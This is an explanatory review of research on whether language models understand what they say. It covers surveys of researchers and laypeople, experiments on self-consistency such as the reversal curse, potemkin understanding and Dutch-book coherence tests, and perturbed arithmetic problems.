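The phrase "only some of the time" fits best when a system gets the same question right on eight attempts out of ten. Language models can do this because the program picks each token partly at random. People make slips too, but a teacher who gets two sums wrong when she is tired doesn't briefly stop understanding arithmetic. She would see the mistakes if someone pointed them out, and she would make fewer after a rest. Chen and colleagues note that poor performance can hide a competence that would appear under other conditions.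 In Reid and Vempala's tests on flow problems, a worked example made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made little or no difference to GPT-4o, and slightly lowered GPT-4's accuracy.

So it matters whether the two wrong answers are slips in applying a sound method or the results of a different method. If a model used a sound method on eight attempts and an unsound one on the other two, it would be odd to say it had a moderately good understanding throughout. On Baumberger's account, we would also have to ask whether the model was committed enough to the sound method to understand the subject through it.

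## How researchers and the public ascribe understanding

Philosophers often defend an account of understanding by appealing to what most people would say about a case, such as that of the daughter who knows only that old batteries burned her house down. Psychologists have tested some of these appeals by surveying people about the cases. Other surveys have asked researchers and the public about understanding in language models.

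### A field split in half

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed at least weakly that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". For a model that also learns from images or other such data, the figure was 67%.

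This statement is weak because it requires only that one possible model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People could agree with it without thinking that any 2022 model understood English. Nearly half still disagreed, which suggests that many objected on principle, perhaps for a reason like Bender and Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning. The higher agreement for models that learn from images fits this explanation.

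The 327 respondents had all recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, and they made up about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Among Americans, 61% agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of Europeans. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample and nothing else had changed, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%. Men were also more likely to agree than women (58% to 37%).

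Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though at most 5% called any of them ill-posed. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language, so some respondents apparently thought that a model could learn to understand from text but that such tests couldn't confirm it.

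Respondents also had to guess how their colleagues would answer. They knew in 2022 that their field was divided over understanding. They predicted that 49% would agree that a text-only model could understand, which was almost exactly right. They were much less accurate about whether larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, predicting 47% agreement when the true figure was 17%.

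These figures are out of date because the models have changed so much. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey, about intelligence rather than understanding, with complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% regarded current systems as intelligent. The earlier question was about what some model could do and this one was about existing systems, so the drop from 51% to 29% does not show a trend. The respondents agreed most on three criteria for intelligence, which were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. The 16.2% who saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely than the others to think that current systems are intelligent.

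### Whether language models know anything

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as many philosophers think, a system that knows nothing doesn't understand anything. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people whether language models have knowledge. About half were philosophers and a little over a third were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
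|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear, thought it had no true answer or wrote in another answer. The groups were small, so 11% of the philosophers is about six people. Few respondents in either group denied that non-human entities in general can know things, so most of the philosophers who said no must have had reasons specific to language models.

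Fierro and colleagues suspect that philosophers and computer scientists disagree partly because they define knowledge differently. They asked respondents to imagine that a scientist had proved that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and then to rate several statements about what it takes to know this. Of the computer scientists, 52% agreed that a true belief is enough, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. But both groups favoured the same definition, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing that people know something when they reach the truth through intellectual virtue, which means roughly that they reached it because they were aiming at it. Different definitions therefore probably explain only part of the disagreement. Most of the computer scientists also reported a better grasp of language models than the philosophers did, which may have affected their answers.

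Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. In a small test, Meta's Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. On a strict definition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is consistent with everything else the system believes, so Llama-3 doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On a definition that requires a true belief and a justification, it does know, because it could give correct reasons step by step. The strict definition seems harsh, since a zoologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with a few exceptions. The survey left out the strict consistency requirement for brevity, so its figures don't show how many people would accept it.

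### What people expect of someone who understands

In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) studied how laypeople use "understands why" and "knows why". In one experiment, 99 adults read about Edward, a student who learns in stages why the dinosaurs died out. At first he has no idea. He then learns that an asteroid impact caused it, but he can't say anything more. Next he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally, though he can't say why other impacts didn't have the same effect. Finally he can explain that too. After each stage, half of the participants rated how far they agreed that Edward *knew* why the dinosaurs died out, and the other half rated how far they agreed that he *understood* why, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

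Average ratings rose at every stage, from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. From Tuesday onwards, participants agreed more readily that Edward knew than that he understood, which matches what most philosophers say about the daughter. However, depth was not enough if the explanation was false. In another experiment, participants gave a man very little credit for understanding the oddities in Mercury's orbit when his explanation was coherent but false. They would presumably judge Kelp's story about elephants on the ocean floor the same way.

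The rising averages suggest that people apply "understand" by degrees, but they don't prove it. An average of 4 could mean that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7. In the second case, participants would all be treating understanding as all-or-nothing and disagreeing only about the threshold. Even a person who chooses 4 may be unsure whether Edward understands, rather than sure that he partly understands. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking participants how well Edward understands and, separately, how confident they are.

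Wilkenfeld and colleagues also propose that people have the word "understand" because it helps them pick out whom to consult. They wrote eight stories about people who lean on a keyboard and make an X appear on the screen. One person knows only which keys he pressed, while another has learned more than anyone else about the machine, down to the physics. Participants rated each person's knowledge and understanding, and said whether that person would be good to ask for help with a technical problem on a computer. On average, the answers about asking for help had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of understanding and 0.68 with ratings of knowledge, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The two correlations were the same when the question was whether to ask the person how to make an X appear, which doesn't require knowing the machine in depth. A follow-up with 47 people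 found a larger gap, of about 0.72 to 0.62, for judgements about who could fix the computer or advise someone else on fixing it.

Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't establish what a word is for. They also excluded about half of the people they recruited for these two experiments, mostly because those people didn't finish or misread the stories. But if Wilkenfeld and colleagues are right, someone who says that a language model understands chemistry is in effect recommending it for other problems in chemistry. That recommendation is riskier for a model than for a person, because some of Reid and Vempala's models could explain algorithms but ran them poorly.

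These experiments can show what people require before they say "understands", but not whether a language model meets that requirement. Participants learned from the story what Edward could explain, whereas finding out what a language model can explain takes a different kind of experiment.

### Luck, chestnuts and a man from a swamp

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand by luck. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested some of the philosophers' examples on the public. In a case adapted from Grimm, Becky sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut with a hammer just as it explodes, and concludes that the hammer broke it. The blacksmith usually times his blows to land just after the hot anvil has burst the chestnut, but this time he swings too early and the hammer breaks it. Becky is right by luck, since the same evidence would have misled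 her a moment earlier or later. Participants still credited her with as much understanding as someone who was right in the ordinary way.

In another version, Becky has a hallucination that happens to match what is happening in front of her. Ratings then fell to about the middle of the scale. Ratings of knowledge and understanding moved together in both versions, which counts against the claim that people tolerate more luck in understanding than in knowledge. But only about 20 readers answered each question in each version, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

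Two other cases are closer to that of a language model. In the first, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to form a man who can explain Mercury's orbit perfectly, despite never having learned anything. Participants rated his understanding only slightly below that of a man who had studied the subject, so they apparently didn't think understanding requires much prior learning. But the story described him as a person with beliefs, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed.

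In the second case, Rebecca learns about the Comanche from a book. When it was the only accurate book on a shelf of bad ones, her luck did not affect how well participants thought she understood the history. When the author had hallucinated the whole book, which happened to be true, participants thought she understood the history less well. Most of the text that language models learn from is more like the first book, since many of its writers had some contact with the facts. If people judged models as they judge Rebecca, mistakes elsewhere in the training text would not by themselves lead people to deny that a model understands what it got right.

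### What people say about chatbots

People may not judge a chatbot by the standards they apply to Edward or Rebecca. The University of Waterloo describes a survey in which Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, reason, make plans or feel emotions. The more people used it, the more likely they were to say it was conscious. Using a chatbot may make it seem conscious, but people who already think it is conscious may also use it more. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a follow-up study in Poland, says most adults in the American survey attributed "at least some" consciousness to ChatGPT, which would include anyone who thinks it is very slightly conscious.

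AI researchers and the public are more willing to ascribe subjective experience to future AI systems. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), both groups estimated, on average, a roughly 70% chance that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2100.

People seem to distinguish experience from thought. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and several other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but not above human adults. They rated it below everything except robots for experience. So the public apparently doesn't share the view that a system must have experiences before it can think, though thinking is not quite the same as understanding.

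Ratings like these can change without any change in the models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and were otherwise as similar as possible. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and understanding how others feel. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings overall than the other groups. Stone found no such effect from changing the wording of a news story, perhaps because a story influences people less than a video.

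The models were the same whichever video people watched. If the groups meant the same thing by the words, they can't all have been right about how much of a mind the models have. Agreement wouldn't have shown that they were right either, since they might all have seen the same misleading video.

Even judgements about whether a person understands something can depend on more than what that person grasps. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that these judgements show the "side-effect effect", which is best known from judgements about intention. If an executive starts a project for profit without caring about its side effects, people tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the project harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the project helps it.

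Chen, Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment nine months later with 604 people, who also used answers from a language model to look up facts. The companion video again raised people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. The machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, even though it had not lowered those ratings in the first experiment.

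## Experiments on whether models are consistent

In the last of these experiments on trust, some of the answers that people received contradicted one another. Researchers can find such contradictions without knowing the right answers, which makes consistency convenient to test. If a model answers that one mountain is higher than another and later denies it, at least one of its answers is wrong. Experiments have tested several kinds of consistency:

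- *Across rewordings.* A model should give the same answer to "Where was Dante born?" and "What was Dante's birthplace?"
- *Across logically related questions.* If it puts the chance of rain at 70%, it should put the chance of no rain at 30%.
- *Between defining and using.* If it can define a haiku, it should be able to write one.
- *Between producing and judging.* If it writes a haiku on request, it should agree afterwards that the result is a haiku.
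- *Across languages.* It should usually give the same answer in English and in Japanese.

### Rewording, reversal and self-checking

Early results were poor. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT and similar models sentences with a missing word, each worded in several ways that meant the same thing. The models often filled the gap differently when the wording changed.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Next-token training helps to explain this, because text that names the son first makes the network better at predicting the mother's name from his, but does little for the opposite prediction. Models can use the fact in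 both directions if the prompt states it, so the problem is recalling the fact rather than understanding how mothers and sons are related. People have a milder form of this problem when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

In 2023, Li and colleagues asked models to produce answers and then judge them. GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time. West and colleagues reported that year that models could often produce better work than people but were worse at answering questions about such work. This was surprising because people usually find it easier to judge a poem than to write one.

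More capable models seem to be somewhat more consistent across rewordings, but the connection is weak. Caspar Oesterheld had 32 models rate critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, including 398 critiques with slightly changed wording. Because a model's ratings vary from one attempt to the next, Oesterheld averaged 20 to 40 ratings of each version. Apart from a correction for the remaining noise, the measure of inconsistency was

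(average rating of one version − average rating of the other)² / variance of the model's ratings across all critiques.

Dividing by the variance stops a model from looking consistent just because it gives everything nearly the same mark. Models that were worse at rating critiques also tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38 when one extreme model is excluded and 0.19 when it is included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, was among the most consistent, so a model can evidently be consistent without being good.

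### Potemkin understanding

The best-known study of the gap between defining a concept and using it is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake façades meant to look like prosperous settlements. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

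They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every valid definition or example of it and 0 to every invalid one, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is as small as possible and, for every f in H,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

Only people who interpret the concept correctly answer every question in S correctly. But this depends on H. If a language model can misinterpret the concept in ways that no person does, it may pass every question in S and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. Its possibility is a precise reason to doubt that a high mark on the bar exam means the same thing for GPT-4 as for a law graduate.

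To look for such cases, they took 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether examples were instances of the concept, produce instances that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

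Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a stable but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. They asked nine models for five true and five false instances of every concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether what it had written was an instance. The table gives plain error rates, so guessing would produce 50% in the first and last columns.

| Model | Classifying: wrong | Producing: wrong | Editing: wrong | Disagrees with its own example |
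|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5% |
| All | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

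DeepSeek-R1 was almost never inconsistent with its own examples, yet it failed more than half of the editing tasks. Claude-3.5 was the best at producing instances but nearly the least consistent. So task failure and inconsistency don't reliably go together. The models that failed tasks while remaining consistent may have had a stable misunderstanding, or the tasks may have been too hard for them.

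### Objections to the potemkin study

Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rates on tasks where guessing would be right half the time, so that 1 means no better than guessing. Their classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong 27.5% of the time, and their incoherence score of 0.22 means that the models were inconsistent 11% of the time. The scaling is legitimate, since 27.5% is a lot of errors when guessing would produce only 50%. But readers will probably take a "rate" of 0.55 to mean that the models got most of the examples wrong. They do not double the rates for producing and editing, which are the more striking result at 40%.

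It is also doubtful that a correct definition is a keystone even for people. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, like Strevens's biology student with his formulas for population size. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They argue from examples that someone who understood the concept would not make the models' mistakes, but the relevant comparison is with people who can state the definition, some of whom don't understand the concept. In a further analysis, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and the models' later performance was only modestly better. The result therefore depends less on definitions, but it still doesn't show how people would do.

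Even people who understand the concepts would make mistakes on some of the tasks. One asked for a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Sometimes every number in the table also had to be different. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task that required them to produce an instance. On psychological biases, Claude-3.5 made no mistakes in producing or editing examples, but it misclassified 31% of the examples it was given. Those examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

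A model can also disagree with its own example without having two conflicting ideas of the concept, just as a man who draws badly can see that his drawing looks nothing like a horse. GPT-4o's poem may be a similar case, especially since models work with tokens and have no direct access to how words sound. This explanation is less plausible for the sunk cost fallacy, which doesn't depend on sound.

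In a second procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, produced versions of its answers with a deliberate subtle error, and graded everything. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model that overlooks a mistake in its own answer may grade the answer as correct, and the procedure would then miss the failure. But it is a lower bound only if every mismatch reflects misunderstanding, and some could instead come from a slip in arithmetic or a strict reading of the instruction to accept only completely correct answers. Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o, the two models that disagreed most with their own examples, had two of the three lowest rates in this procedure.

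The study is good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to how well the model could use the concept. It is weaker evidence that the models made mistakes no human would make, which the argument about exams requires.

### Newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared what ten models produce with how they judge it. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the study used 12 tests and 491 concepts drawn from existing exams and professional tasks. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. It might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" while leaving 8, 9 and 10 among the options. In another test, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example, listed its attributes,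 and then denied that the example had all of them.

They adjusted each score for guessing, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Models scored 0.89 on average when they judged examples they had meant to be valid, and 0.67 on examples they had meant to be invalid. If chance agreement is one half, they agreed with themselves about 94% and 84% of the time. The average rate of disagreement is 11%, the same as in the earlier study. The two studies used different concepts and questions, and each model chose its own labels for the concepts, so the matching rates don't prove that consistency hasn't improved, but the newer models clearly still disagreed with themselves.

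The models did worst when they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then recognise that the reason was incomplete. The average score was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. A model could score low either because it overlooked a gap in its reasoning or because it ignored the instruction and wrote a complete explanation, which it then correctly judged to be complete.

The most unexpected result comes from medicine, where Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models more often repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed, such as pointing a patient in roughly the right direction but leaving out when to seek urgent care. This held even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. In the fitted equation, a rise of 0.1 in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Part of the explanation may be that a model that approves whatever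 it has written will be very consistent but will never catch its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency to say yes from consistent use of a concept. The pattern also rests on differences among only ten models. Within a single model, the concepts it handled more consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes, and the association weakens a lot without the test on incomplete reasons.

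*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to the original gap between stating a rule and using it. Three models each had five trials in an imaginary world where force is mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its trials because it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules for use. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed at other stages. Two trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a newer model could still lose a rule between stating it and preparing to apply it.

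### Inconsistency as a certain loss

Counting contradictions works for yes-or-no answers. For probabilities, an older method also measures how bad the contradiction is. It treats the probability a model gives to a statement as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and lets a trader buy or sell tickets at those prices. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that they could all belong to a single probability distribution, exactly when no trader can be certain of a profit. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

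Suppose a model gives "it will rain" a probability of 0.70 and "it will not rain" a probability of 0.45. A trader sells half a ticket on each and receives

½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.575.

Exactly one of the statements will turn out to be true, so the trader pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.075 whatever the weather. The limit of one ticket in total matters, since otherwise the trader could make the profit as large as they liked by betting more. For a statement p and its negation, the certain profit is

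|P(p) + P(not p) − 1| / 2.

The profit also measures how far the model is from being coherent. Lowering both probabilities by 0.075, to 0.625 and 0.375, makes them add up to 1, and no smaller change to both would do it.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this method to 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and had to forecast the next one. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a moderate fall, 0.3833 to a moderate rise and 0.8167 to a moderate move in either direction, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Buying a third of a ticket on each of the first two and selling a third of a ticket on the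 last guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

The average certain profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore more coherent than all the newer models in the test. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, although accuracy varied much less. A coherent set of forecasts can still be entirely wrong, like Kelp's story about elephants on the ocean floor.

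They then looked more closely at GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks. Some of these remarks increased the certain profit roughly tenfold. The largest effects came from an expression of optimism and an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was "around 70%", which one could perhaps treat as weak evidence. But forecasts also became significantly less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning.

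Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model could make coherent forecasts when it saw the related questions together, but didn't give those same forecasts when asked each question separately. David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton were similarly inconsistent until he considered them together. Whether this counts against the model's understanding depends partly on whether S, the system being assessed, is the model answering one question or the model working through the whole set.

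### A definition of understanding by betting

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a proposal by one independent researcher, uses the same bets to define degrees of understanding. It draws on Brandom's view that meaning depends on inferences. Under this definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines bets on at most k logically related statements can be certain of a profit above ε. Understanding is better when k is larger and ε is smaller. The model with the inconsistent rain forecast fails to reach degree (2, 0.05) because a trader can make a certain profit of 0.075 by betting on two statements.

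Checking larger combinations of statements can expose a problem that checking pairs would miss. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C" and only 0.5 to "A is higher than C". Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but the three together are not. The first two imply a probability of at least 0.8 that both statements are true, and the third statement must be true whenever they are. A trader who sells a third of a ticket on each of the first two statements and buys a third of a ticket on the third is certain to make at least 0.1.

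The definition doesn't put all models in a single order. If one model loses at most 0.01 on pairs and 0.20 on triples, and another loses 0.04 and 0.05, neither has the higher degree overall. Dragonevskiy also argues that understanding *must* come in degrees, because checking a large set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete, and so runs into the difficulty that Cherniak described for beliefs. This doesn't follow, because checking someone else's probabilities can be hard even when having coherent ones is easy. For example, a system that treats one complete story as certain can answer questions built from "and", "or" and "not" by consulting the story, and will never contradict itself.

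Dragonevskiy also gives an argument for why ordinary training might produce inconsistency. Suppose half the authors in a training set blame a fire on batteries and half blame arson, and that 80% of the formal writing comes from the first group and 80% of the casual writing from the second. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give batteries a probability of 0.80 when the question is formal and 0.20 when it is casual. Buying half a ticket at the lower price and selling half at the higher one earns 0.30, whatever caused the fire. Each prediction is right as a guess about what such an author would write, but the two are inconsistent as answers about the fire, since the user's tone is no evidence of what caused it. A larger training set with the same pattern would not help, but the second stage of training might if it rewarded the model for giving the same answer in both styles.

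Dragonevskiy tested small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The main test, specified in advance, found almost no inconsistency. The median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 for every model, below the 0.05 that would have made the problem worth pursuing. Larger effects appeared only in a later analysis of the same data. When the same question appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. This comparison changes both the language and the format, so it can't separate their effects.

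The later analysis also compared subjects. For the 7-billion-weight model, the median profit was 0.00 on questions about capital cities but 0.43 on questions about which mountain was higher, where the maximum for a pair is 0.50. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". But the model may equally have understood "higher than" and not known how high the mountains were. A person who doesn't know which of two mountains is higher can still say that if one is, the other isn't. The test would have to separate that understanding of "higher than" from knowledge of geography.

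Dragonevskiy then trained models to avoid guaranteed losses. In the first attempt, half of the runs failed. Some models gave nearly everything a probability of 0.5, and others became extremely confident in answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. Adding a penalty for confidence in false answers mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the models became much more coherent, with a median loss on a statement and its negation of 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training, but their accuracy on facts stayed about the same.

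Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a consistent believer in a flat Earth would meet the definition, as would a model that always gave 0.5 to both a statement and its negation. The near-perfect scores of the 7-billion-weight model in the main test came partly from answering almost everything with extreme confidence. The definition is therefore better read as a measure of one thing that understanding may require than as a definition of understanding.

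### When languages should disagree

All of these tests need someone to decide which questions are equivalent. That is easy for "p" and "not p", but can be harder for translations. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses two questions that Mizumoto had earlier put to speakers of English and Japanese. The first is whether someone who has never skied, but has learned about it from textbooks and videos, knows how to ski. The second is whether someone who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training, knows how to sing.

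Most English speakers say no to the first question and yes to the second, while most Japanese speakers say the opposite. Mizumoto and colleagues think this is because the standard Japanese translation of "knows how to" applies to different people than the English phrase does, not because the two groups disagree about the facts. Perhaps the Japanese phrase has more to do with knowing how one ought to do something than with being able to do it. If they are right, a model that gave the same answer in both languages would be wrong in one of them.

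In 2024 they gave the cases to four chatbots, at least five times in each language. The table shows how often people and chatbots answered yes.

| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
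| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

ChatGPT and Claude look perfectly consistent, but their answers differed from those of most speakers in two of the four columns. Copilot's answers matched the majority in all four, but not in Japanese on a similar case about swimming. Gemini's answer on singing changed between languages, but in the wrong direction. Copilot and ChatGPT used the same underlying model, so the difference between them probably came from how Microsoft and OpenAI had adapted it.

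When the researchers pointed out that Copilot had answered differently in the two languages, it agreed that this was inconsistent and withdrew one of its answers. A bilingual person who understood both expressions could have explained why both answers were right. Copilot had apparently learned how speakers of each language use the words without being able to explain the difference.

None of this justifies changing an answer about the height of a mountain, because "higher" presumably means the same in English and Russian. Copilot's original answers were consistent in the sense that matters, since they could all be true together. The cases show that researchers testing for consistency can't count every difference between languages as a contradiction.

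### How consistent people are

People contradict themselves too, and psychologists have measured it for decades. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. About 85% of participants thought it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The betting measure applies to people as well. If someone gives the first description a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.20, a trader can sell them half a ticket on the first, buy half a ticket on the second from them, and be certain of gaining at least 0.05.

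Rewording also changes people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22% chose the certain option. Irrelevant numbers, much like a phone battery level of 70%, also affect people's answers. In another of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

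So these inconsistencies don't by themselves show that a model lacks understanding, unless they also show that people do. They also don't show that models and people make mistakes for the same reasons. Participants in the Linda experiment did worse than GPT-OSS-120B in one respect. They got the order wrong even with both descriptions in front of them, whereas the model became nearly coherent once it was given all the questions together. But most people who can define a haiku correctly probably wouldn't reject their own example of one a minute later.

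A fair comparison must give people and models the same task under similar conditions, which researchers have rarely done. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models are worse than people at understanding simple statements. It argues that the earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. It also argues that people and weaker models had trouble with the same questions, those where it might be reasonable to read more into a statement than it strictly says.

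Another difference is that the models couldn't check an answer against their earlier ones, because Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new session. Someone who answers 14 questions in one sitting remembers most of their earlier answers and can stick to them even without a settled view. To match the models' situation, researchers would have to question people on separate occasions, after they had forgotten what they said before.

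## Experiments that change what matters in a problem

A model can answer reworded questions consistently and still base its answers on irrelevant features. To find out what its answers depend on, researchers change the question in ways that should alter the answer and in ways that shouldn't. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses "sensitivity" for responding to changes that matter and "robustness" for ignoring those that don't. Sensitivity to relevant features, as a requirement for understanding, is broader and includes both abilities.

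### Four versions of one problem

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have?

44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190

Imagine three systems that get this right. One works the answer out from the story. Another has memorised that the answer to the problem about Oliver is 190. The last does the obvious sums and then subtracts any number left over, a habit that often works because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. Changing the problem separates them:

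| Version | Works it out | Memorised the answer | Subtracts leftover numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Friday's figure is 50 | 208 | 190 (wrong) | 208 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 190 | 185 (wrong) |
| Oliver throws away five of Sunday's kiwis | 185 | 190 (wrong) | 185 |

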